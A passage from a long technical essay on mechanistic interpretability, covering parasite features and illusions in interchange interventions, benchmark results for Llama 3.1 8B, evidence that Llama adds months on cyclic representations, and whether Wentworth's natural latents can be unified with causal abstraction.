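where $e$ is the largest value, in either direction, that an ordinary state has along the steering direction, $g$ is the smallest gap between an ordinary state and a steering threshold, and $r$ is the largest difference within a class along the discriminative direction. In the gender example, $m$ only has to exceed about 0.25, and the 45-degree feature has an $m$ of 0.5. A rotation can't amplify, so it needs the discriminative direction to separate the classes by more, and the paper proves a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions.

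The gender rule still fails one part of the full test, because it predicts "are" after "the woman" without an intervention, but the model outputs "is". The experiments on agreement therefore measured whether a swap made the predicted kind of verb more likely. They used maps that rotate the activations and then apply a linear map to just two of the resulting coordinates, which makes them only slightly more flexible than rotations. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best such map multiplied the odds of the predicted verb by about 17, compared with about 8 for the best plain rotation. In GPT-2 Medium, both kinds of map multiplied the odds by about 12, so plain rotations may find parasites too.

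Two-digit addition is a more serious case because researchers had proposed the hypothesis being tested. Llama 3.1 8B gets over 99% of these sums right, and one hypothesis, from an interpretability benchmark, is that it keeps a variable for whether the last digits add up to more than 9 and require carrying a one. If so, swapping "no carry" from $18 + 11$ into $27 + 64$ should change the answer from 91 to 81. Searches using plain rotations had found no such variable, but a search using the slightly more flexible maps found one that passed the test with high accuracy.

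The paper gives several reasons to think that this variable is a parasite. The same kind of map could use the carry to raise or lower the answer by any number from 1 to 9 with at least 96.6% accuracy, though nobody thinks that Llama adds or subtracts 7, for example, when it carries. Deleting the two dimensions the map had found reduced the model's accuracy on ordinary sums only from 99.1% to 98.8%. That is slightly lower than the average of 99.1% after deleting random pairs of dimensions, and models can sometimes compensate for missing parts, so the deletion alone doesn't prove that the variable is a parasite.

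The researchers also moved states around the plane that the map had found and checked where the answer changed. Sums with and without a carry were separated along one diagonal, within a region where the answer stayed the same. The answer changed only along the other diagonal. When they repeated the test for ordinary number agreement, however, the singular and plural sentences already lay inside the regions that produce singular and plural verbs.

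| Model | Property the map reads | Output the map changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5b | gender of the subject | singular or plural verb | odds multiplied by about 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | whether a sum needs a carry | answer moves by 1 to 9 | at least 96.6% accuracy |
| Llama 3.1 8B | whether a review is about food or entertainment | positive or negative sentiment | odds multiplied by about 37 |

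The two main cases have opposite weaknesses. The gender rule is certainly false, but it passes only a test of changes. The carry variable can pass the full test because Llama adds correctly, but the claim that Llama doesn't use it rests on indirect evidence. Llama could also have a genuine carry variable somewhere else, perhaps encoded non-linearly.

### Illusions and unnatural states

In 2024, Aleksandar Makelov and colleagues described the *interpretability illusion*, which is closely related to parasite features. It involves a direction that separates the inputs but has no effect on the output, and a dormant direction that doesn't separate the inputs but would change the output if activated. Suppose one unit holds a feature $x$ that later layers ignore, while another unit is always zero but would affect the output if it weren't. Swapping activations along the diagonal between them moves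 part of the difference in $x$ into the dormant unit, which changes the output.

Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that using an ignored direction is not in itself a sign of error. A network might write $x$ into both units even though later layers read only the second. The network's real representation of $x$ then lies along the diagonal, partly in a direction that later layers ignore, so swapping along the diagonal is the right way to change it.

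We can distinguish these two simple cases by swapping only the part of the feature that later layers read. Swapping the second unit alone changes the output if both units hold $x$, but does nothing if the second unit is always zero. The same check catches the gender example, because "the man" and "the woman" have the same value for number. It doesn't catch every parasite feature, since a model may read the discriminative direction for some other purpose. For example, a real model needs a subject's gender to predict "he" or "she".

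More generally, a swap can put the network into a state that no input produces, as when the gender neuron becomes 0. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2026, finds that this happens both in theory and in practice, and argues that the harm depends on what the researcher claims. If a swap triggers a pathway that produces some behaviour, it shows that the pathway exists, but it may not support the stronger claim that the network normally uses that pathway.

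Some unnatural states are harmless. Suppose the next layer computes only $h_1 - h_2$ and $2h_1 - 2h_2$. Adding 1 to both $h_1$ and $h_2$ leaves both results unchanged, so it cannot affect anything later. But it changes the separate terms, so an intervention that is harmless for a claim about the layer's output can still mislead someone who wants to know how each term contributes. The paper uses "pernicious" for unnatural states that activate computations that would otherwise stay idle.

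The paper's remedy is to train the alignment map to produce natural activations as well as the right output. In the adding network, swapping $a + b = 9$ into (1, 2, 3) should give a state like one the network reaches on an input such as (4, 5, 3), where $a + b$ is 9 and $c$ is 3. In tests, this training reduced the divergence from natural states and could improve swaps on inputs unlike those used for training. It also targets the freedom that Sutter and colleagues' proof depends on, because the map is trained not to send mixed combinations to whatever unused state gives the right answer.

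It would count against the gender parasite too, because no sentence with a feminine singular subject puts the model in the state $(0, 0.5)$. But the new state has to be compared with the states the model enters on inputs that have the same high-level values. Looking natural in general isn't enough, because the steering direction in a parasite feature is one the model normally uses, so a swap may produce a state that the model does enter, but only on quite different inputs.

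### Several explanations for one network

Even when an explanation passes every test and involves no illusion, other explanations may fit equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, by Maxime Méloux and colleagues, shows that several algorithms can fit the same network and that one algorithm can fit several parts of it. Statisticians call such a problem *non-identifiable*, because the evidence doesn't single out one answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) likewise notes that more than one alignment map can connect a given network to a given high-level model.

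Conflicting explanations can all pass a causal abstraction test even when the map between network and explanation is simple. Suppose a network adds $a$, $b$ and $c$, and one of its layers stores them in separate units. Then "add $a$ and $b$ first", "add $b$ and $c$ first" and "add $a$ and $c$ first" all score 100% at that layer. None of them is an artefact, since someone can use any of the three to control the network.

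Non-identifiability and parasite features are different problems, because a search could have only one solution and that solution could be a parasite. But parasites make non-identifiability worse, since every suitable pair of a discriminative direction and a steering direction adds another explanation that passes the test.

### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Geiger, Harding and Icard connect Sutter and colleagues' theorem to an older problem in philosophy. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that almost any object implements almost any computation if any mapping from physical states to computational states is acceptable. Many philosophers hoped to prevent this by requiring the mapping to preserve cause and effect. The theorem shows that this requirement isn't enough for neural networks if the mapping is otherwise unrestricted.

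They accept even these strange maps as implementations, as they did with their alternative equality circuit, because the maps still show how to control the network in the high-level model's terms. This seems too generous to the map in the adding example, which provides control only because whoever built it had already worked out the answer to each of the 999,000 swaps.

They also consider the theorem to have little practical relevance, saying that Sutter and colleagues could not learn the required maps even with reversible networks of several layers. In the main experiments, this failure occurred only for the hypothesis that the network copies the first object. For the other hypotheses, reversible networks learned maps that scored almost perfectly.

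Their case is stronger on what makes an explanation good. A good explanation should predict unobserved cases and help to predict what a model will do after further training. A map that depends on a table of past answers can't help with either. One of Sutter and colleagues' experiments supports this. The learned non-linear map did badly when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, so its success with familiar names had not come from a general way of finding the order of the names.

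On this view, allowing only linear maps reflects an empirical hypothesis about how a kind of network encodes information, and the right restriction may differ between brains and language models, or between tasks. A linear map that keeps working on new kinds of input supports the hypothesis for that variable. If the map fails, a researcher has reason to try a richer one and check that it also works on new kinds of input.

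Whether new inputs expose a parasite feature depends on which inputs are chosen. In the sentiment experiment, the map learned to make a review more negative by swapping in a food-related subject. Testing swaps on new vocabulary would not have revealed the problem, because the map still worked on nouns and adjectives that were absent from its training data. The directions for food and sentiment also apply to those words, so combining them has the same effect.

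Predictions about ordinary behaviour show that the subject doesn't determine the sentiment. If it did, Llama would classify a description of a delicious breakfast as negative, and it doesn't. Ordinary sums can't test the carry variable this way, because every correct method of addition gives the same answers, but the model's occasional mistakes might. If Llama uses the variable, it should tend to get the tens digit wrong when the variable has the wrong value. If the variable is a parasite, its value should have no particular connection with the errors.

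### Natural latents as a limit on the map

Another possible limit is to accept a high-level variable only if it is also a natural latent over suitable parts of the system. This is appealing because mediation and redundancy don't depend on the alignment map, so a flexible map could not be tuned to satisfy them. The idea is a conjecture, and no published work seems to have tested it.

That independence is also a weakness, because the natural latent conditions concern only the distribution of ordinary states, while the map in Sutter and colleagues' proof relies on states that no input produces. Applied to the inputs alone, the conditions would not exclude the gender parasite either. A story that mentions "the woman", "her" and "she" reveals the same gender several times, so gender may well be a natural latent over parts of the text, even though the parasite's claim about gender's effect on the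 verb is false.

We could instead require the variable to be a natural latent over one part of the input and one part of the output. We can infer the subject's number from either a plural subject or a plural verb, but we can't infer gender from the verb in "the woman is". Number would then meet the redundancy condition and gender would not, as we would want. But if every woman in the data appeared in a plural phrase and every man in a singular one, gender would meet it too.

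The requirement would also reject some variables that networks really use. The staircase variable, which a network computes from two independent switches, is not redundant over them. A genuine carry variable would also fail, because neither last digit alone determines whether there is a carry. For example, $7 + 4$ produces a carry but $7 + 1$ doesn't. Natural latents are therefore more promising for checking concepts that recur across a text, such as whether the subject is singular or plural, than for checking the intermediate steps of a calculation.

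A stricter version would also check for redundancy after a swap. If the swap has changed the subject's number, the new number should be readable from each of several later parts of the network. In the gender example, the verb would change, but it would not be readable from any later part that the subject had become a woman. This version would test whether the swap changed the concept as well as the output, though it could wrongly reject a variable that only one later component uses.

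## Which framework has more experimental support

Causal abstraction has far more experimental support than natural latents. A framework has some support if researchers can use it to design experiments, more if it passes an experiment it could have failed, and more still if the result holds in settings nobody designed it for. Researchers have run many experiments with interchange interventions, but most of these test a hypothesis about one particular network rather than causal abstraction itself. There seems to be no published experiment that measures the two defining conditions of natural latents in a trained network.

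### Early tests on language models

Geiger and colleagues ran one of the first tests in 2021, using networks trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For example, "every baker eats no bread" contradicts "no angry baker eats no bread". The hypothesis was that a network compares matching phrases in the two sentences, such as their objects, and then combines the comparisons step by step. BERT, a language model already trained on a large body of text, got 88% of new sentence pairs right, while a simpler recurrent network got 46%, although both had scored above 99% on their training sentences. Swapping internal states between inputs showed that BERT partly followed the proposed procedure and that the recurrent network did not. The method can therefore give a negative result, but the recurrent network was easy to reject because its low accuracy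 already ruled out a procedure that always gives the right answer.

Two years later, *Interpretability at Scale* applied distributed alignment search to Alpaca, a model with 7 billion weights. Alpaca's task was to output "yes" only if a price lay between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55, and it was right 85% of the time. The study compared four causal models that all solve the task perfectly, so accuracy on the task could not distinguish them. Two check the price against the limits, one with a variable for the lower limit only and the other with a variable for each limit. Their best scores were 90% and 86%, compared with about 50% for random rotations. The third calculates how far the price is from the midpoint of the range, and the fourth stores the range as a single unit. These two reached only 70% and 72%, compared with about 60% for random rotations.

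This was a better test because two plausible hypotheses failed it. But the researchers searched only 7 of the model's 32 layers, and only the words from the price onwards, so Alpaca could still store the range as a unit at an earlier word.

The successful alignments also carried over to new settings. One learned with limits of $5.49 and $8.49 lost no accuracy when the limits changed to $2.51 and $5.51, scoring 95%. Another still scored 83% when irrelevant text came before the instruction, and 83% when Alpaca had to answer "True" or "False" instead of "Yes" or "No".

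### A common benchmark

These early studies used different tasks and networks, so it was hard to tell which methods worked best. Aaron Mueller and colleagues released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark in 2025 to allow direct comparisons. It has one part on *circuits*, the sets of components that a model needs for a task, and another on causal variables. For the second part, a researcher submits a map from a model's activations to new coordinates, its inverse, and a list of the coordinates supposed to hold a given variable. The organisers then run interchange interventions on test examples the researcher has not seen.

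*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on an open competition that used the benchmark. Only one team entered the part on causal variables, submitting two methods that extend distributed alignment search by passing the coordinates through non-linear functions during training. The table gives each method's interchange intervention accuracy in its best layer of Llama 3.1 8B.

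| Variable | Swapping the whole activation vector | Swapping selected neurons | Distributed alignment search | Best result from the new methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent of a city | 62% | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| Country of a city | 53% | 59% | 64% | 79% |
| Language of a city | 57% | 64% | 70% | 79% |
| Carry in two-digit addition | 45% | 58% | 65% | 65% |
| Position of the right answer in a list | 68% | 73% | 91% | 94% |
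| Letter of the right answer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The first column is the baseline, which swaps everything in the best layer. For the letter of the right answer, the baseline already gets a perfect score, so the other perfect scores in that row don't show that anyone has isolated the variable. The results for the answer's position are more informative, because distributed alignment search beats the baseline by 23 points.

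The scores for cities are harder to interpret. Swapping the value at a good site for "country" should change the model's answer about a city's country but not its answers about the continent or language. The hypothesis treats these as separate variables, so a successful swap could produce a Paris that is in Japan, in Europe, and French-speaking, a combination no real city has. If Llama partly computes the continent from the country, the hypothesis is wrong, and even a perfect method would get a low score.

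The benchmark has no way to detect this. Its purpose is to rank methods, so it assumes that the model has the variable and counts a low score against the method. The carry variable shows why the assumption matters. The simpler of the two new methods, the only one with a reported result for the carry, did not improve on 65% for Llama. For the smaller model Gemma-2 2B, distributed alignment search scored 35%, the same as swapping the whole vector. Either the methods are too weak to find the carry, or the models don't use one. (The more flexible search that did find a carry variable in Llama had probably found a parasite.)

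Arad and colleagues warn that non-linear maps may find variables that the model doesn't have, and ask for more checks. Their results ease this concern somewhat for the two new methods, which use the non-linear functions only during training. The simpler method also does about as well as the more powerful one wherever both have scores, so the improvement doesn't seem to come mainly from the extra flexibility.

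### How Llama adds months

*Arithmetic in the Wild* is a more revealing test because it compares two specific explanations of how a model gets its answers. Llama 3.1 8B correctly answers 82% of questions such as "what month is six months after August?" when the number of months is at most 12, and it does better with weekdays and hours. Earlier research had found that language models arrange the months in a circle, and that small networks trained on clock-like arithmetic also compute with circles. This suggested that Llama might move six steps around a circle of twelve months. The alternative was that it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, as in ordinary arithmetic, and then converts 14 into February.

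The researchers first used distributed alignment search to find where the calculation happens. Just before one component of layer 18, they could swap the starting month or the number of months to add with more than 95% accuracy. Just after that component, accuracy for the starting month fell by about 80 percentage points, and they could swap the answer instead. The same pattern appeared for weekdays, hours and plain addition, although they ran a separate search for each task.

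High accuracy at this stage didn't favour either hypothesis, because swapping the state after layer 18 into another question about months would make the model answer "February" whether that state held "14" or "February". To test which it held, the researchers swapped states between different tasks. When they moved the state from "six months after August" into an addition problem, Llama answered 14. Sometimes it answered 114 instead, perhaps because sums in calendar questions are always small, so the model doesn't represent the hundreds digit. If both kinds of answer count as correct, the prediction held in over 60% of cases, and Llama never answered with a month.

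Questions whose sums were 3 and 15 gave the most direct evidence against the circle of months. Both have the answer "March", so on a circle of twelve months they would end at the same point, but they produced different numbers after the swap into addition. For months questions that Llama got wrong, the swap still recovered the correct sum 63% of the time. For example, Llama fails on "twenty months after October", but the state it passes on often contains the right sum, 30.

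Swaps in the other direction also worked, though less consistently. Moving the state from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months made Llama answer "February". Accuracy was at least 40% on all three calendar tasks, and for months it about matched the model's normal accuracy.

The researchers then found that Llama represents a sum by its position in several repeating cycles, of lengths 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100. The cycle of length 10 tracks the last digit, so 4 and 14 have the same position in it. The researchers learned to read these positions from addition problems alone, and could then change Llama's answers about months, weekdays and hours by altering them. They had to make the altered signals ten times stronger than normal, which suggests that the cycles are not the whole mechanism. Signals that strong may also have put the model into unnatural states.

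Twenty-eight neurons, about 0.2% of those in that part of layer 18, do most of the addition. Switching them off reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%. Switching off all the others in that part of the layer instead reduced it only to 86%.

These findings may also explain the poor scores for the carry variable, since both experiments used Llama 3.1 8B. Adding on a dial requires no carrying. On a dial with 100 positions, a turn of 27 followed by a turn of 64 ends at 91, without a separate step to carry the 1 from 7 + 4. If Llama adds this way, a search for a separate carry variable should fail, and the benchmark has been giving methods low scores for not finding a variable that the model doesn't have. The study didn't test this explanation, so it remains an inference.

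### What these results confirm

The cyclic addition study confirms a hypothesis about one model, Llama 3.1 8B, and says that the mechanism can't be assumed to exist in others. It tested only questions that involve counting forwards, and did not work out how the model turns a sum of 14 into February.

The study doesn't confirm causal abstraction in the same sense. If Llama had moved around a circle of months, causal abstraction would have described that result just as well. The core of the framework is a definition of when one causal model summarises another, and no experiment on a language model can refute a definition. The experiments do show that the definition is useful, because it led researchers to swaps that distinguished between explanations that predict the same ordinary answers.

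People who use the framework usually also believe that trained networks have summaries simple enough for people to understand, which could be false. The experiments support this belief for certain tasks, but researchers chose those tasks because they already knew how to solve them and because the models did well. The benchmark includes only models that are at least 75% accurate on a task, and the Alpaca study left out price ranges narrower than $2.50 or wider than $7.50, where the model made too many errors. This selection is reasonable, since there has to be some regular behaviour to explain. But it means the successes provide little evidence about tasks for which nobody can write down a candidate algorithm, which include most of what people use language models for.

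The transfer results are the strongest evidence that the explanations are useful beyond the original experiments. Researchers learned to read an internal representation using sums, then used it to change the model's answers about weekdays, so it is unlikely to be an accident of one dataset. So far, these transfers have been within a single model and between closely related tasks. Using the explanation to repair the model would be more demanding. Llama often computes the right sum and then names the wrong month, so someone could try to correct only the last step.

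### The missing experiments on natural latents

In 2023, Jenner, Lang and Chan called it worrying that nobody had run major experiments on natural abstractions, the broader research programme that includes natural latents. Wentworth had described the programme's central hypothesis as mainly an empirical claim, and had developed the theory to test that hypothesis. On three occasions in 2021 he seemed optimistic about running experiments soon, but two years later Jenner, Lang and Chan weren't sure that the theory was much closer to a major test. They also argued that ordinary interpretability research was already making progress on whether different systems learn the same concepts.

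Wentworth replied that he had run some fairly simple checks the previous summer on networks that recognise handwritten digits. These concerned an older version of the theory, which described what information survives over long distances. He said he had a lot of evidence for a rough version of the hypothesis, though not all in a form that others could assess. He ran experiments when they helped him find the right theory quickly, not to produce an impressive demonstration. He also thought it would be hard to know whether an experiment was measuring the right thing until the details of the theory were settled.

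In 2023, it was reasonable to wait before testing natural latents experimentally. Many of the theorems then applied only to infinite systems, and Wentworth admitted that the finite case had been harder than he expected. The case for waiting is weaker now, because the current definitions of mediation and redundancy apply to finite systems and express errors in bits.

Nevertheless, no published work since then seems to have measured the two conditions in a trained network. The numerical results described earlier come from an idealised coin and from searches over small artificial distributions, so they test the mathematics and not any claim about minds. As evidence that minds share concepts, Wentworth and Lorell cite children's quick word learning, the interpretable structures in neural networks, and the fact that engineers can combine pieces of separately trained networks into one that works.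 But any theory on which minds converge would predict these observations, so they don't favour mediation and redundancy over other explanations.

One of the 2023 critics later wrote that they stood by their criticisms and that people seemed to be discussing natural abstractions much less. They suggested this was because Wentworth was writing less about the subject and other kinds of safety research had drawn attention away. The lack of experiments may partly reflect a lack of people to run them, and is not evidence that the theory is false.

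There are at least two proposals for computing natural latents. *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling* suggests replacing every observable with a new value drawn from its distribution given the others, and using the new values as the latent. For two strings that share their first bit, this keeps the shared bit and randomises the rest, so the result contains the natural latent plus some noise. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests adding up the information a small variable carries about each observable, and looking for the variable with the highest total. In the same example, the shared bit scores 2, because it provides one bit of information about each string, while an unshared bit scores 1. According to the post, this should be easier than optimising mediation and redundancy directly.

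### Why the conditions are hard to measure

Even writing down the distribution is impossible for most real objects. If we divide a wooden chair into 20 patches and each can be in 10 states, a full table needs $10^{20}$ entries. Estimating the errors from a sample avoids the table but can give badly wrong answers. Suppose we label 1,000 photographs by flipping a coin. No two photographs are identical, so within the sample each photograph determines its label, and a naive estimate of the conditional entropy of the label given the photograph is zero, although the true value is 1 bit.

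For redundancy there is a good solution. A researcher can train a program $q$ to predict the latent from one observable and test it on new data. The program's average error in bits can't be lower than the true uncertainty, apart from sampling error:

$$H(\Lambda \mid X_i) \le \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 q(\Lambda \mid X_i)\big]$$

With real data, researchers can show that a latent is redundant by finding a good predictor. For mediation, the most they can do is try to refute it and fail, because proving it would require showing that the observables share nothing once the latent is known. A program that finds no remaining connection may just be too weak. For instance, one observable could contain an encrypted copy of part of the other, and no practical test would find it.

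The choice of observables creates a different problem, because it can determine the result. If a researcher compares a photograph with a slightly compressed copy, nearly everything in the picture will be redundant. If they compare photographs of the same street on two different days, the buildings will be redundant but the cars and people mostly won't. A researcher who can change the observables after seeing the data can make many concepts pass or fail, so a fair test has to fix the observables in advance.

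The theorems are also informative only when the errors are small. For example, if a yes-or-no concept has 1 bit of uncertainty and a program can recognise it from either half of a photograph 96% of the time, each half leaves about 0.24 bits of uncertainty. The central theorem counts this redundancy error twice, for a total of 0.48 bits, so it is informative only if the mediation error is below 0.52 bits. The two halves also share their lighting, camera and setting, and if a latent omits any of these, its mediation error can easily exceed that limit.

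The guarantees are weaker for noisy latents. If two observables share 1 bit of information, the best published bound is useful only when the latent's errors total less than about 0.01 bits.

The translation theorem also requires two agents to make exactly the same predictions, which two trained networks will never do. *Minimal Motivation of Natural Latents* points out that two agents could in principle settle small differences by experiment, but with the two disks from earlier, that would take about a thousand pairs. If a translation between two real networks failed, a defender of the theorem could always blame a small disagreement between the networks' predictions.

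### A test for each framework

An experiment could count against the claim that natural latents explain which concepts minds share, though not against the theorem about translation, which is mathematical. One feasible experiment uses photographs and two separately trained vision networks. The researchers first fix the left and right halves of each photograph as the observables, then choose two groups of properties. Either half is enough to recognise a property in the first group, such as whether it is night or whether the scene is indoors. Properties in the second group require both halves, such as whether there are more people on the left than on the right. The two groups should be equally common and equally easy to read from each network when it sees the whole photograph.

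Next, the researchers fit a rotation between the two networks on other photographs, without using any of these properties, and measure how well each property transfers from one network to the other. If redundancy explains why networks share concepts, the first group, whose properties are visible in either half of a photograph, should transfer better. If the second group transfers just as well across many pairs of networks and several ways of dividing the photographs, redundancy is not what makes these concepts shared. Better transfer in the first group would be weaker evidence for the redundancy explanation, because its properties may also be simpler. The test does not cover mediation, but it avoids the hardest measurement and needs only existing tools.

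Experiments could refute causal abstraction when it is used as a theory of concepts, under which a network has a concept if some part of it plays the right causal role. People who have the concept "August" can use it to count months, and they also know what season it is in, how many days it has, and that it comes after May. A researcher could use distributed alignment search to find the coordinates that represent the month in counting questions, then keep those coordinates fixed and swap their values in all the other kinds of question about months that the model answers well. If those coordinates hold the concept, replacing April's values with August's should change all the answers to match August.

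It would count against causal abstraction if the frozen swap worked only for counting, while a new search succeeded for every other kind of question but found unrelated coordinates each time. Interchange interventions would then have picked out a dozen different representations of "month" in one model, each useful for controlling one task. If most everyday concepts behaved like this in several models, causal abstraction would still be a good theory of how networks perform particular tasks, but it would not identify what people mean by a concept.

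The existing evidence is encouraging but narrow. The coordinates in *Arithmetic in the Wild* overlapped between tasks, most strongly in similar layers, but every task involved addition. A defender could also reply that the concept is the whole collection of task-specific coordinates. This reply could be used to explain away any result unless the researcher says beforehand which collections count as a single concept, for example by requiring that coordinates learned from half of the question types also work on the other half.

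## Whether the two frameworks can be unified

Natural latents and causal abstraction grew partly out of the same question. In 2019 and 2020, Wentworth wrote *Abstraction 2020*, a sequence of posts working towards a theory of abstraction for agents that are part of the world they reason about. Eleven of its 26 posts have "causal" or "causality" in their titles. In *What is Abstraction?*, he looked for abstractions that let us answer large classes of questions about interventions. *Examples of Causal Abstraction* treats the detailed model and the summary as two causal models whose interventions correspond. When a commenter on that post pointed him to Beckers and Halpern's paper, Wentworth replied that he was working on essentially the same problem.

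### What natural latents kept and dropped

In the 2020 theory, a summary of one part of the world must keep everything that matters to distant parts. When someone types "4+3" into a computer, for example, the exact voltages on the chip make no difference to what appears on the screen, because noise wipes out everything except the digital values. Applying this to every part at once gives a condition on the whole system. If $X_i$ is the detailed state of part $i$ and $Z_i$ is its summary, then distant parts are independent once we know their summaries:

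$$P(X_1, \dots, X_n \mid Z_1, \dots, Z_n) = \prod_i P(X_i \mid Z_i)$$

The summaries must also be sufficient to answer questions about interventions on distant parts. Wentworth thought that requiring the right answer for every low-level intervention was too strict, since the equations for fluids fail if someone pushes all the molecules in a region into one corner. A weaker version uses a detailed state drawn at random from those that fit the high-level setting, much like the intervention distributions of Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern. From these conditions he derived that causal links carry over between levels, so changing one part affects the details of a distant part if and only if it affects that part's summary. He had seen many examples of people learning summaries like this, but could not yet explain why they would.

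The independence condition remains in natural latents as mediation. But the 2020 definition gave each part its own summary, and the summaries could differ and influence one another, whereas a natural latent is a single variable that can be inferred from each part alone. In the example of the staircase with two switches and a lamp, the 2020 summaries are the two switch positions and whether the lamp is lit, and a simple rule links them. These parts have no natural latent, because the lamp alone doesn't reveal either switch's position.

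The theory of natural latents no longer addresses interventions. Wentworth and Lorell still draw arrows from latents to observables, but they take the joint distribution as given and use the diagrams only to describe it. For instance, if all the variables are independent, the distribution satisfies every possible diagram over them. The theory has instead gained a redundancy condition, which the translatability theorem depends on.

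### Why observation is not enough

Suppose two newspapers always print the same election result and have nothing else in common. The result is an exact natural latent over the two papers. Both papers might get it from a news agency, or the second might copy the first. If an editor changes the result in the first paper, the result in the second will change only if the second paper copies the first. The joint distribution is the same in both cases, so we can't distinguish them by checking mediation and redundancy.

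Elias Bareinboim, Juan Correa, Duligur Ibeling and Thomas Icard proved that this situation is typical. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost all causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, the joint distribution of the variables does not determine the answers to some questions about interventions. Any bridge from natural latents to causal abstraction therefore needs either extra assumptions or data from interventions.

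In simple cases, modest assumptions are enough. Suppose $X_1$ happens before $X_2$, and any outside influence on both reaches $X_2$ only through $X_1$. Then setting $X_1$ to $x$ has the same effect on $X_2$ as $X_1$ happening to be $x$. If the two have an exact natural latent, $\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$, then after we set $X_1$ to any value $x$ that it ordinarily takes, redundancy gives

$$f_2(X_2) = f_1(x)$$

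and mediation gives

$$P(X_2 \mid do(X_1 = x)) = P(X_2 \mid \Lambda = f_1(x))$$

where $do$ marks an intervention. Because of redundancy, a high-level model with two variables, in which the second copies the first, correctly predicts the result of the intervention. Because of mediation, the summary omits nothing about $X_1$ that affects $X_2$. Under these assumptions, an exact natural latent is also a correct causal summary.

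This argument applies to an example from Wentworth and Lorell, a process that conserves one component of its state and scrambles the rest. One such process is a dial that shows a number from 0 to 11 and moves forward at each step by an odd number of places, with every odd number from 1 to 11 equally likely. Someone who knows the current number can predict only whether the next one will be odd or even. Whether the dial starts on an even number is therefore an exact natural latent over two successive readings. If we turn the dial by hand from 3 to 4, the model that tracks only whether the number is odd or even correctly predicts that the next number will be odd.

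The argument is harder to extend to approximate latents, because their errors are averages over ordinary states, and an intervention can make a rare state common. It also fails for two parts of the same layer of a neural network, because the input reaches each part separately. Whole layers meet the assumptions, but the natural latent over them is the entire prompt.

AI researchers can get around the causal hierarchy theorem by running interventions on the network itself. Researchers studying the weather or a brain have to rely on assumptions such as a known causal graph. *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations* (2025) proves a graphical criterion for identifying causal quantities when the true model is unavailable. It also extends causal abstraction to summaries like total cholesterol, where interventions that look identical at the high level have different effects.

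Researchers have proposed several more general ways to connect shared information with causal structure. Category-theoretic accounts, causal representation learning and unsupervised discovery all have theorems. But using natural latents to propose variables for causal tests is only a suggestion, and Erik Jenner's programme on computations is still largely a suggestion too. There seems to be no published theorem that derives a causal abstraction from the natural latent conditions.

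### Natural latents propose, interventions test

A researcher could use natural latents to choose candidate variables and interchange interventions to test them. They would first choose several parts of a network, such as its states at different words, and look for a variable that satisfies mediation and redundancy over those parts. *Natural latent maximizes sum of mutual information with each observable* suggests one way to do this search, which would produce a function for each part that computes the variable's value from that part. The researcher would then freeze these functions so that nobody can tune them to pass the causal test. Finally, they would check whether changing the variable changes the output as a high-level model predicts.

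The functions only read a value, but an intervention has to write a new one. Mediation suggests a way to do that. Suppose a text refers to someone as "the woman", "her" and "she", and gender is a natural latent over the network's states at those three places. To change the gender, a researcher can replace each state with one from the matching place in a text about a man. If gender is all that the three states have in common, the replacements can come from three different texts, and the combination will be as typical as any the network produces for a man.

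If the states also share information about the language of the text, mixing English and French replacements would create a combination that no normal text produces. The mediation error measures this problem directly, because it is the divergence between the combinations that occur and those that mixing creates. It doesn't measure conflicts with the rest of the network, which still has its states from the original text.

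Replacing whole states changes everything else in them along with gender, so the experiment needs a control in which the replacements come from other texts about women. If the output changes only when the gender does, gender is probably responsible. This control is much like a causal scrubbing test.

The procedure would find variables that several parts of a network share and that the network uses, but it could miss variables like the one in the staircase. So it would find the overlap between the frameworks but would not provide a theory that covers both.

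### Preserving the answers to chosen questions

Category theory is a branch of mathematics that studies how processes fit together without looking inside them. Lorenz and Tull use it because researchers have produced many related definitions of causal abstraction and don't agree on when to use each. Lorenz and Tull describe a model by the questions it can be used to answer, such as how the outputs are distributed for given inputs, with or without an intervention on some variable.

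A high-level model is an abstraction if summarising the low-level answer gives the same result as putting the high-level question to the summarised input:

$$\tau_Y \circ Q_L = Q_H \circ \tau_X$$

Here $Q_L$ and $Q_H$ are matching questions at the two levels, $\tau_X$ summarises the input and $\tau_Y$ the answer, and the circle means we apply the right-hand step first. If the questions are about interventions, this is the familiar comparison of two routes. With other questions, the same equation covers interchange interventions, counterfactuals and quantum circuits.

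Exact transformations translate each concrete low-level intervention into a high-level one. Lorenz and Tull argue that, for most definitions of causal abstraction, it is more fundamental to work in the other direction, starting from each high-level question and finding its low-level counterpart.

Wentworth's first definition, in 2019, similarly kept exactly the information needed for a chosen set of questions. His objection that any map can count as an abstraction if we choose questions to suit it also applies to the category-theoretic framework, because that framework takes the questions as given.

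The natural latent conditions partly fit the framework because it allows questions without interventions. For redundancy, we ask what $X_2$ is likely to be, given $X_1$, and summarise each observable by the value of the latent. The high-level answer is that the two values are equal, which is always right. But a constant summary also satisfies the equation, so the equation doesn't guarantee that the summary explains anything.

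*Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (Englberger and Dhami, 2025) gives a variant of its main definition that matches mediation more closely. The main definition groups together values that have the same effects, while the variant groups values by how causes affect them. The variant also requires the summary to be a *sufficient statistic*, which means that once we know the summary, the remaining details give no more information about the cause.

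They illustrate this with voters who may see an advertisement. In a version with invented numbers, one voter supports a proposition with probability 50% and another with probability 20%, and the advertisement raises these to 80% and 50%. If exactly one of them votes yes, there is an 80% chance that it is the first voter, whether or not the advertisement ran. The total number of yes votes therefore contains all the information the votes carry about whether the advertisement ran, even though the voters differ. In the language of natural latents, the total mediates between the advertisement and the votes. It is not redundant, because knowing whether the advertisement ran leaves the total uncertain.

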